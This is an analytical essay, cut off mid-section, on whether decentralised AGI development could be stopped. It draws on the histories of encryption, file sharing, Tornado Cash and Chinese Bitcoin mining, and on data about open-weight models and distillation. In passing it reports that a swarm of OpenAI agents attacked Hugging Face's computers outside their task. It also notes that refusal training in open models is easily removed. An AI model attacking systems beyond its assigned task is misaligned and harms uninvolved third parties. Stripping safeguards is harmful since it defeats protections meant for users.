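# Whether decentralised AGI development can be prevented, and what the answer means for a global regime

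## The claim, its premises and the background needed to judge it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. A handful of companies are trying to build it, and since about 2023 researchers, campaigners and lately the companies' own staff have asked governments to slow or limit the work. A common reply is that an international agreement would be futile because someone would build AGI anyway, perhaps a hostile state, a secret laboratory, or thousands of volunteers who pool their computers over the internet.

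People with very different aims make this reply. Ben Goertzel is building an AGI system, Hyperon, that he wants to run on scattered computers with no central owner. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, he writes that in the world Hyperon would bring about, a pause "was never enforceable", and describes the present as "a world where the capability reaches everyone regardless". In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They hold that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies "regardless of what choices we make now", and that bans "only delay the inevitable".

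Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, and writes at length about the dangers of AI. But in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he called the idea of stopping AI development or even substantially slowing it "fundamentally untenable". He wrote that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. A participant in *Does AI governance needs a Federalist papers debate?*, a LessWrong forum discussion, went further, arguing that even full international cooperation would "simply allow some new decentralized crypto org to take the lead".

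### The argument in five premises

None of these writers sets out the whole argument. Assembled from their parts, it has five premises:

1. Nobody can contain the knowledge, the code and the finished models.
2. Costs will fall until small groups can afford to build AGI.
3. Someone will always want to build it.
4. No authority could find and stop them all.
5. A regime that does not stop everyone is worthless.

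Premises 1 to 4 lead to the conclusion that someone will build AGI regardless of what governments do. Together with premise 5, this leads to a second conclusion, that no global regime is feasible, meaning that none could achieve its purpose. A global regime here means rules on AI development that bind at least the leading AI powers and include some way to check compliance.

How much each premise matters depends on who is building AGI. Premise 2 makes no difference for a large state, which can already pay for the most expensive training runs. For a group of volunteers, the claim depends almost entirely on premise 2.

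Goertzel provides much of the support for premises 1 and 2. He points out that anyone who holds a model's files can train away its safety behaviour, and that Hyperon would need only ordinary machines. For premise 3, Barnett and colleagues note that two people have often invented the same thing independently (Charles Hall and Paul Héroult found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886, on different continents). They add that any nation which refuses AI will fall far behind the rest. Oblinger, in an essay arguing that nobody can in practice stop AGI, compares the problem with climate change, where decades of scientific consensus have only modestly slowed emissions. The essay's explanation is that companies and nations rarely act against profit and power unless they are certain of disaster. For premise 4, Oblinger says the remaining steps to AGI probably do not involve anything as easy to watch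 as a large training run.

People rarely defend Premise 5 in print, and its clearest wording comes from a critic. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) collected the reasons people had given her for not trying to slow AI down. Behind these reasons, she suspected a habit of treating a regulation as worthless if it won't obstruct every dangerous project, and a delay as no delay if it can't last forever. She thought this was a bad habit, but allowed that her diagnosis might be unfair.

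Goertzel's version also depends on how much hardware AGI needs. The first of his seven "hinges" for AI strategy is whether AGI will require a giant, hugely expensive supercomputer. He accepts that governments could monitor and limit it if so, which makes keeping it locked down a real option, but that option mostly disappears if AGI can run on everyday hardware. His confidence that nobody could enforce a pause therefore depends on his confidence that Hyperon, or something like it, will work.

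### How developers make a frontier model

The *frontier* is the most capable AI systems that exist at a given time, and the developers who make them. Nearly all of these systems are neural networks, which are layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a *weight* (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). Training produces the weights, and they make up the finished model. They fit in a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model and alter it.

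In pre-training, the first stage of development, the network predicts what comes next in an enormous body of text and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the prediction is off. Post-training then shapes the resulting model. Its most important method is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as mathematics or programming problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to high scores. Running the trained model also needs chips every time anyone uses it. "Reasoning" models need more of them because they write out intermediate steps before they answer.

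According to the safety report, gains in AI models since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when models are used, whereas earlier gains came largely from making models bigger. This shift complicates regulation because several legal frameworks classify models by the amount of computation used in pre-training.

*Training compute* is the total arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. If an H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, sustains about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second during training, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 30,000 of them a little over three months.

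Besides chips, a developer needs electricity, data, skilled people and methods. The safety report puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The largest training runs of 2025 drew well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) cites projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Data is less scarce, since most of what models learn from is public. Amodei calls the formula for building powerful AI "incredibly simple" and says such AI almost emerges by itself from the right mix of data and computation. If he is right, the scarce inputs are chips, electricity and people who know how to use them at scale.

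The United States has most of the largest AI data centres. Citing the research group Epoch AI, Liang (2026) reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that, as of July 2026, more than 60 giant AI data centres were operating or under construction, with the capacity of about 12 million H100s. China had three of the top 60. These giant sites account for roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute, so a rule that covered only them would miss most of the chips, though each of the other sites is smaller. The chip supply chain is even more concentrated. Josh You found, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

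### Four routes to decentralised AGI

From here on, "decentralised development" means AGI development that no single government or small group of companies could halt. Four different kinds of development fit this definition, and they escape different controls. Many of these controls are forms of *compute governance*, which regulates AI development through AI chips and data centres, using measures such as export controls, registration and limits on training compute.

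The cheapest route is to build on a model that someone else has paid to train. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, and the best of them trail the frontier by months. A group that starts from one skips pre-training, so its own run may fall far below a limit on training compute. According to the safety report, nobody can recall such a model after release, its safeguards are easier to remove, and people can use it unmonitored. But Kryś and colleagues point out that running one at scale still takes specialised chips, which are mostly in centralised clusters and cost more than most actors can pay.

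A second possibility is *decentralised training*, in which many independent owners train a new model together over the internet, ideally with no coordinator. Kryś and colleagues distinguish this from *distributed training*, in which one owner trains a model across several of its own sites, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5, and a government that wants to stop the run knows whom to contact. A decentralised network could reorganise itself when machines drop out and accept replacements without anyone's approval. At frontier scale, inspectors who look for large sites would miss such a network, and a shutdown order would have no obvious recipient. Hu (2025), in *Is Decentralized Artificial Intelligence Governable?*, adds that these networks cross borders and so resist traditional regulators. By mid-2025 start-ups had trained models of around 10 billion weights in this way, but no system was yet fully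 decentralised. Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to stay relevant, because the new methods change how people can combine chips but don't reduce how many they need.

Another form of decentralised development is ordinary competition among many companies and states, each using ordinary data centres under its own government. It is neither hidden nor technically new. No single country's law covers all of it, and a pause that one country declares alone would not stop it, which is the situation Amodei described in January. An agreement between the governments concerned could still cover it. Carl Shulman, commenting on Sharpe's *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (2025), argued that the American and Chinese governments could stop their own companies from racing if they took the risk seriously enough to want to. He expected cooperation between the two governments to be much harder than either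 controlling its own firms.

Finally, a state or company might work in secret. It could conceal a site, or it could split a training run into smaller jobs across different cloud providers, so that no provider sees anything large enough to report. Kryś and colleagues call this splitting "compute structuring" and think it would be difficult to detect unless the providers share information. A hidden project escapes every rule that relies on honest declaration, including registration and reporting thresholds. It still needs chips and power, which inspectors and intelligence services can look for.

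People often use evidence about one route in arguments about another. If a model file spreads across the internet in an afternoon, we learn little about whether volunteers can assemble enough chips to train its successor. Likewise, a rival state's data centre is not evidence that a small group could build one.

### Three readings of "regardless"

The first conclusion, "Someone will build AGI regardless", is also ambiguous. It may mean that no rule against building AGI will ever hold, which is how Goertzel talks about a pause. It may mean that AGI will arrive eventually whatever anyone does, as Barnett and colleagues say outright. Or it may mean that AGI will arrive before safety research and defences are ready for it.

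Only this last reading contains a deadline, and it can be false while the other two are true. Suppose AGI would arrive in 2030 without a treaty, and safety researchers need until 2034 to learn how to control it. Governments sign a treaty in 2027, but several cheat from the first year. The treaty collapses in 2035, and AGI follows in 2036. The rule did not hold and AGI came in the end, but researchers had learned how to control it two years earlier.

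Barnett and colleagues grant that barriers cause delay, so they do not claim that rules never slow anything, even by a month. If they made that much stronger claim, the first reading would settle the question of timing as well.

Amodei's change of position in 2026 shows how much depends on the deadline. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities because AI had begun to speed up the development of AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that had nothing to do with their task. A pause had made little sense to him in 2023, when models were so weak that researchers could learn little from them about controlling strong ones. Now, he wrote, even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on safety. But in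 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still described stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable".

### The main positions

Those who think AGI or its equivalent is inevitable disagree about what to do. Barnett and colleagues want to hasten it because they expect full automation to bring enormous benefits. Goertzel wants it to grow on an open network that its many participants govern together. According to Goertzel, OpenAI wants the United States to stay ahead and defensive uses of AI to outgrow offensive ones.

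Others reject the determinism itself. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago replies to Mechanize that societies can steer which technologies come first. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. They favour *resilience* over drastic intervention. By resilience they mean policy that accepts the spread of a capability and reduces the harm it can do.

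The remaining positions all involve going slower. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier companies said the world lacks the tools for a deliberate pace and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Amodei would begin with independent evaluators inside each company, then coordinate the democracies, and then seek an understanding with authoritarian governments. Under a plan described in Axios' *First look* (2026), all the major powers would make a deal, with a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China that might spread progress towards superintelligence over a decade. Sharpe would not build AGI until there is good reason to think it safe, and would have governments agree now on the warning signs that should trigger a worldwide pause.

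## What happened when governments tried to suppress software

Premise 1 is that nobody can contain the knowledge, code and models behind AI. The evidence for it comes mostly from earlier software, such as the encryption programs that American export law failed to keep in the country and the file-sharing networks that continued after Napster shut down. Governments never eliminated these programs, but they had more success in reducing how many people used them and in keeping companies from offering them.

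### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s American law still classed strong encryption software as a munition, which nobody could export without a licence. In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, and people abroad were soon using it. In his Senate testimony, Zimmermann (1996) called PGP the de facto worldwide standard.

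The US Customs Service investigated Zimmermann for three years. Reason's *Code Blues* (1994) reported that he could go to prison for four years if convicted of exporting munitions. In a declaration that EFF, a digital-rights group, has put online, he says customs officers detained him at an airport near Washington in 1994 and questioned him without a lawyer. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging anyone. Zimmermann had maintained throughout that he did not put the program on the internet himself, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996). Who uploaded the program made no difference to its spread, since a single upload was enough.

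In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, and Zimmermann applied for a licence to export it. BRG's *Pretty, Pretty, Pretty Good Privacy* explains that the constitutional protection of speech would oblige the government to allow the book's export, and that it could then hardly prosecute him for exporting the same text as a file. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it.

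The export rules had far more effect on companies. For much of the 1990s an American firm could easily get permission to export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. Each extra bit doubles the number an eavesdropper has to try, so a 128-bit key has roughly 3 × 10²⁶ times as many. Netscape therefore offered two versions of its web browser, with 128-bit keys for Americans and 40-bit keys for everyone else. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a message from the 40-bit version in eight days, using about 120 workstations. Some of the weak code outlasted the rules by years, and in 2015 researchers discovered that attackers could make many browsers and websites fall back on it.

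The legal challenge came from Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who sued when the government told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption method he had written. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that source code was protected speech. phreak.fm (2026) credits the case with finishing what the PGP fight had started. But the court withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, and the government changed the rules before the rehearing, so the ruling never became binding law. The Clinton administration had already loosened the controls in 1996. Its January 2000 rules let companies export strong encryption in ordinary products after a single review, and let anyone publish source code online if they notified the government.

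In another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan use this history to argue against drastic restrictions on AI. They note that court rulings and executive action rolled back the encryption controls, and that encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. They also recall a bill that followed the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. Its first draft would have banned all bomb-making information from the internet, but the version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped a crime.

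The encryption controls also had few supporters outside the security agencies. Software companies were losing foreign sales, civil-liberties groups were challenging the controls in court, and Zimmermann testified to the Senate in support of a bill to relax them. Within months of PGP's release, the controls had failed to stop it, and no amount of political support would have changed that. By contrast, companies obeyed the limits on key length until the government gave them up.

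### File sharing

Napster, which opened in 1999, let people copy music from one another's computers. The songs never passed through the company's machines, but its servers held the index of which users had which songs. The record companies sued, an appeals court ruled against Napster in February 2001, and by July the service had shut down.

Later file-sharing systems had no central index. Gnutella and Kazaa spread the index over users' computers. BitTorrent, which Bram Cohen released in 2001, cuts a file into pieces, and everyone who downloads a piece passes it on. At first users needed a server to find one another, but from 2005 their programs could do this without a server. Courts went on closing companies, including Grokster, which lost in the US Supreme Court in 2005. They could not close BitTorrent, because it is a published set of rules for exchanging data and anyone can write a program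 that follows them. In 2006 Swedish police raided The Pirate Bay, the best-known site for finding BitTorrent files, but it was back within days. A court convicted its founders in 2009, but the site stayed up.

In October 1999 Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, posted DeCSS, a short program that removed the copy protection from DVDs. The film studios sued *2600*, a hacker magazine, and in 2000 a New York judge barred it from posting the program or linking to it. The appeals court accepted that code is speech but upheld the ban. By then people had printed DeCSS on T-shirts, and one enthusiast had encoded it as a prime number. Norwegian courts acquitted Johansen twice. The film studios had much more success against 321 Studios, a company that sold DVD-copying software in shops. It closed in 2004 after several courts ordered it to stop.

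Economists have measured how enforcement affected piracy. Adrian Adermon and Che-Yuan Liang (2014), in *Piracy and Music Sales*, studied a 2009 Swedish law that made it easier for copyright holders to identify file sharers. Internet traffic fell by 16% and music sales rose by 36% in the first six months, but the effect then almost disappeared, probably because few people were prosecuted. Brett Danaher, Michael Smith and Rahul Telang (2016), in *Website Blocking Revisited*, studied the blocking of 53 piracy sites by British internet providers in November 2014. Visits to those sites fell by about 90%, and total piracy by the affected users fell by 22%. An earlier block on The Pirate Bay alone had mostly sent people to other sites. It seems that most people will give up a banned program if it becomes inconvenient enough to use and the authorities keep enforcing the ban. That was most of what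 the record companies needed, but it would be much less reassuring if a single determined user could do the damage.

### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash hides the trail of cryptocurrency payments. Anyone can see payments on Ethereum, a public ledger that thousands of computers maintain together. A Tornado Cash user pays a fixed sum, such as 1 ether, into a common pool and later uses a secret key to withdraw the same sum to a new address. If a thousand people have each paid in once, an observer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of guessing whose money has come out. The pools are *smart contracts*, programs that are stored on the ledger and run automatically. In 2020 the developers permanently gave up the power to alter them, and since then nobody has been able to change the pools or take them down.

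On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury banned Americans from dealing with Tornado Cash, which it accused of laundering more than $7 billion, some of it for North Korean hackers. Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, used Ethereum's public records to measure the effect. Average weekly deposits fell from 1,184 to 307 and withdrawals from 1,093 to 341, and use stayed low through December 2023, when their data ended. Tornado Cash's pools still worked as before, but the main websites through which people used them had gone offline, and some cryptocurrency exchanges had begun to block transactions involving them. Some of the remaining use was legal, since the sanctions applied mostly to Americans.

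Users rushed to withdraw their money from Tornado Cash after the sanctions, and most of them did not come back. Deposits built up again anyway, and every pool except the largest ended up holding more than before the sanctions. A fuller pool hides its users better, so Tornado Cash still worked for anyone willing to make some effort, though Brownworth and colleagues think having fewer distinct users made it less private than before.

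Ethereum's own operators could have done more damage. Firms called builders assemble payments into blocks, and operators called proposers choose which block to add to the ledger. Twelve builders made about 79% of the blocks. For a year, builders as a group showed little sign of avoiding Tornado Cash. After a federal court upheld the sanctions in August 2023, several large builders stopped including its payments, and two builders came to make over half of the blocks that still contained them. The two largest proposers kept accepting such blocks even though they paid 15 to 23% less in fees, according to Liberty Street Economics' *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025). They probably did so because they believed nobody should censor the ledger. Ethereum was designed to have no centre, but in practice it relied on a few large operators, and some of them changed their behaviour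 once the law was clear.

The sanctions eventually failed in court. In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit ruled that the Treasury's emergency powers reach only "property", and that the unalterable contracts are not property (Willett 2024, *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*). Levy, in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, explains the reasoning that nobody can own the code because nobody can control it or exclude anyone else from it. By the same logic, he says, the Treasury could not use those powers to ban Bitcoin. But the court was interpreting a 1970s statute, which it suggested Congress might update, and it did not hold that the United States could never ban such software. The Treasury lifted the sanctions on 21 March 2025 (Reuters, *US scraps sanctions on Tornado Cash*), but one of the three founders remained under sanctions and the prosecutions continued (Greenbacker, Hutchison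 and colleagues 2025, *A Whirlwind of Change*).

A Dutch court had already sentenced another founder, Alexey Pertsev, to five years and four months for money laundering. He argued that the program's design made it impossible for him to prevent abuse. The court replied that the design was his own work, and that he should have built in a way to act against abuse if he wanted one (Rechtspraak's *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars* (2024)). Pertsev is appealing, and the moderator of a 2026 panel hoped for a hearing in 2027. His lawyer told the panel that the contracts "are still being used", according to *Can Code Commit a Crime?* by the DeFi Education Fund, which campaigns for decentralised finance.

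The American case against the third founder, Roman Storm, is unresolved. In August 2025 a jury convicted him on one count of money transmitting but could not agree on the more serious charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that prosecutors want to retry him on those two counts, which carry up to 40 years, and that the judge had not yet ruled on his request for an acquittal. Prosecutors have had more success against mixers that somebody runs as a service. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that an appeals court upheld the conviction of the operator of one such mixer, Bitcoin Fog.

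None of these prosecutions can remove the existing pools. They may discourage other developers from writing similar software, or at least from doing so under their own names, but no one has measured that effect well.

### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin is also software that anyone can copy, but keeping it running takes a lot of hardware and electricity. Computers called miners compete to guess a number, and the winner adds the next block to Bitcoin's ledger and collects new bitcoins. The network's *hash rate* is the number of guesses that all the miners together make each second. China had about half of the world's hash rate before its government banned mining in June 2021, according to The Block's *New data confirm that many Bitcoin miners kept operating in China*.

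The ban immediately cut the world's hash rate, which fell to a low of 57 exahashes per second on 27 June 2021. The hash rate that miners reported from China was almost zero in July and August. But by 21 December the world total was back at 194 exahashes, close to its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it set a record of 248. As machines moved abroad, the American share rose from 22% in June 2021 to 38% the following January. Kazakhstan had 18% by August, but then power cuts, an internet shutdown and higher taxes drove some miners out. These figures come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022).

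China reappeared in the data in September 2021 with 22% of the world total, and it still had 21% the following January. The Cambridge researchers doubt that so much mining could have restarted within a month. They think many Chinese miners had never stopped, and had hidden behind foreign internet addresses until they felt safe. If so, the recorded fall to zero overstated the real decline. Underground miners kept their sites small and scattered, and some used off-grid electricity.

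After the ban, China's share of the world's mining fell from about half to about a fifth. The world total had hardly changed, so if the reported locations are roughly right, enforcement removed more than half of the country's mining. The remaining fifth was about 40 exahashes per second in January 2022, which would have required more than a gigawatt of power even with the most efficient machines on sale in 2021. The largest AI training runs of 2025 drew a little over a tenth as much. One of the world's most capable police states had either failed to find or chosen to ignore a large amount of hardware spread over many small sites.

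The recovery of the world total is weaker evidence for Premise 1 than it looks. Nobody has tried to ban mining everywhere, and miners could ship their machines to Texas or Kazakhstan because mining was legal there. China's ban therefore shows what happens when one country bans an activity that others allow, which is the situation a global regime is meant to prevent.

### Copying a program and producing the next one

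In all these cases the finished program survived, because anyone with a copy could easily make more. The authorities reached the companies, websites and exchanges that most people depended on, and in China much of the hardware too. How much this achieved depended on their goal. Their actions reduced the number of people using Tornado Cash, but could not stop skilled launderers from using it.

Once someone has released an AI model's weights, copies will spread as PGP's did, though running a large model takes far more hardware than encrypting an email. Published methods spread even more easily. New versions of PGP took only programmers' time, which volunteers were happy to give. But a new frontier model needs a vast number of chips running for months, so developing one is much closer to cryptocurrency mining.

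PGP was also good enough for its purpose when it spread, so later controls could not take away anything its users needed. If no existing model is yet AGI, copying the best one will not produce AGI. Someone would still have to develop it further, and Premise 1 does not cover whether they will have the means. If Goertzel is right that AGI will run on ordinary machines, the comparison with PGP still holds.

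The comparison with mining also has limits, because a secret training run would be easier to hide in one respect and harder in another. A hidden miner has to stay hidden for as long as the business lasts, but a training run has to stay hidden only until it finishes, and its product is then a file. China's underground miners were active from at least September 2021 to January 2022, which is longer than a frontier training run needs to take. Training is harder to hide by scattering machines over many small sites. Miners could do this with little loss because each machine guesses on its own, but chips that train a model together have to exchange results constantly, so scattering them would slow the run down.

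Kapoor and Narayanan reject the idea of a physical bottleneck, arguing that AI has nothing comparable to enriched uranium, that the core techniques are well known, and that rivals, especially states, can match the frontier within months. All of this could be true and a new frontier model could still be out of reach for anyone who lacks the chips. They also warn that one breakthrough in cheap training could undo a policy of non-proliferation, which tries to stop a capability from spreading. This is a good reason to worry about such a policy, but it concerns falling costs, which belong to Premise 2. In *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024), the internet governance scholar Milton Mueller argues more broadly that AI cannot be separated from the rest of computing, so governing it would mean controlling chips, networks, data and software together, and that no state has supreme authority over all of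 them. China cut cryptocurrency mining without governing the rest of computing, because it could target machines that did one job and used a lot of electricity. But it had no power over mining in Texas, which supports Mueller's point about authority.

Political support may matter as much as technology. American courts have treated code as speech, so a ban on publishing models or methods would face a challenge like Bernstein's, although the DeCSS ruling shows that such a ban can survive one. Limits on who may operate tens of thousands of chips together would be easier to defend because they don't restrict publishing. The industry is also less united than it was over encryption. In the 1990s software companies lobbied to end the controls, whereas the AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for the means to slow their own industry down.

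## Open-weight models: what release makes permanent and what it does not

Open-weight AI models are the closest thing today to PGP. When the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its model Kimi K3 in July 2026, it gave up control of them as completely as Zimmermann did of PGP, and the copies are permanent. But few companies can make a model that good, so new models that good will keep appearing only as long as those companies keep releasing them.

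### What someone with the weights can do

Anyone who has a model's weights can run it, pass it on, fine-tune it on data of their own choosing, or remove its safeguards. A company that keeps its weights private trains its model to refuse harmful requests, and it also monitors use, blocks dangerous exchanges and bans abusive customers. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), monitoring and bans require control over access, so they stop working once the weights are public, and refusal training is often easy to reverse. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, cites research from May 2026 that found reversing it quick and painless. Safeguards hardly hindered AISI's own tests. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a task, the testers asked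 again.

The developer of a closed model can also withdraw it. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreigner, even one inside the United States. As Khawam recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide. No order could do that to Kimi K3, because deleting every copy Moonshot owns would not affect anyone else's. According to Tech Policy Press, open-weight models had escaped American export licensing because nobody can practically contain them after publication.

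Running a large model is harder than copying it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), which at one byte each would fit on an external hard drive. But a model runs quickly only if its weights are in the chips' own memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so K3 would need 35 of them for the weights alone. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster 2026) says that the most capable models can need hardware costing millions of dollars to run at full capacity.

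Users can instead rent cheap access from a hosting company. AISI estimated that one of its long simulated cyberattacks would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, against $85 with the American models it compared them to. But a hosting company can monitor its customers, and a government can regulate the hosting company. Someone who runs a model on their own hardware avoids both the monitoring and the regulation, and smaller models make that affordable. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the frontier's performance within a year.

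Having a model's weights is not enough to train its successor. The published file leaves out most of the information about how the model was trained. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the information about training data that the usual definition of open-source AI requires. Training a successor also takes a lot of computation. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. That would occupy 2,000 H100s for about twelve weeks. GPT-5 probably took eleven times as much, though Epoch AI calls that estimate speculative. Volunteers with home computers could not manage a run like K2.5's, but many companies could afford one, so expertise may be the scarcest requirement at this scale.

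Altering a model is also becoming harder to distinguish from building a better one. Moonshot announced its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026. Maier reports that it has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its post-training, for which Moonshot used substantially more reinforcement learning. Another company with K3's weights and enough chips could have tried the same thing. If progress comes increasingly from post-training, releasing a model gives away more than it used to, because whoever picks it up has to pay only for the last stage of training.

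### How far open models trail the frontier

The *lag* is the time between a capability first appearing at the frontier and its appearing in an open-weight model. In July 2026 AISI estimated the lag for cybersecurity at 4 to 7 months, based on two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models of four months earlier. The second was a set of simulated computer networks for the model to attack without help. In one of these attacks, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the network tests weaker evidence because there are fewer of them.

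*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days. Mozilla estimated a lag of 4.4 months using data on the length of tasks that models can complete, which means the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open ones can.

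| Estimate | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, January to September 2025 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall capability | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall capability | 4 months |
| Comparison of 17 benchmarks, May 2026 | 9 public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| Comparison of 17 benchmarks, May 2026 | 8 private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
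| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photographs | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall scores, best open model | 93 days |

Some of the variation comes from the choice of subject, since open models seem to be further behind in cybersecurity and visual reasoning than overall. The comparison of 17 benchmarks suggests that secrecy matters too, because open models lagged almost twice as far on benchmarks whose questions are private. Public questions may end up in a model's training data, or a developer may tune the model to them. If developers of open models do more of this tuning than closed developers do, the private figure is closer to the truth, and the lag on real work could be longer still. But private benchmarks can also overstate the lag.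 To keep their questions secret, the people who run them often test open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes work slightly worse than the original.

The estimates also disagree about the trend. AISI found that the lag in cybersecurity had shrunk since 2025. On the 17 benchmarks, the lag was shortest in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and had grown since. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against measuring every generation of models with one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark belongs to a particular era. Open models were probably between three and ten months behind in 2026, but it is much less certain whether the lag is growing or shrinking.

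These methods also count only capabilities that open models have already matched. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, and R1 reached several of the same scores on 20 January 2025, which counts as a lag of 4.3 months. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI had recorded, and AISI says its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat them. In May, Epoch AI measured the gap in points on its index as well as in months. The gap in points widens on the day a new closed model appears, while the lag in months can grow only as time passes. Epoch AI found a gap of 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

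All the estimates measure the lag from the date a closed model becomes public, when its developer has already had it for some time. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July involved an unreleased model that was more capable than the best one it was selling, according to Uren. If a developer finishes a model three months before releasing it, a measured lag of four months means that the capability has existed for seven by the time an open model matches it. The public therefore gets each capability later than the table suggests, though Moonshot's researchers aren't necessarily further behind OpenAI's than it suggests, because open developers hold models back too.

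A model can be months behind the frontier and still be dangerous. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the leading open model in Epoch's cybersecurity tests, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. GLM-5.3 will fall further behind the frontier every month, but it will keep this ability.

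### Distillation

Chinese companies may be keeping the lag short partly by learning from American models. In *distillation*, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. Some of a model's abilities can therefore spread even if its weights are perfectly secure. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models.

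In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science office, accused Moonshot of building an internal platform to distil American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible. Uren took these statements as a sign that the administration had settled its internal debate and now regarded Chinese distillation as theft of American intellectual property.

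People disagree about how much of the Chinese models' success distillation explains. Uren doubts that it is the whole reason, and cites two other sceptics. Dean Ball did not think distillation could explain how good Kimi K3 was, even though he works for OpenAI, which has good reason to blame it. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, thinks that people overstate its effect and that changes in training methods are making it less important.

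If distillation from American models accounts for most of China's progress, a slowdown at the American frontier would slow Chinese developers too. They would also find it hard to take the lead, because a model gains less from training on another's answers as it catches up. If Ball and Lambert are right, Chinese companies could keep advancing without American models, and only an agreement that included China would slow them.

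### Who supplies the leading open models

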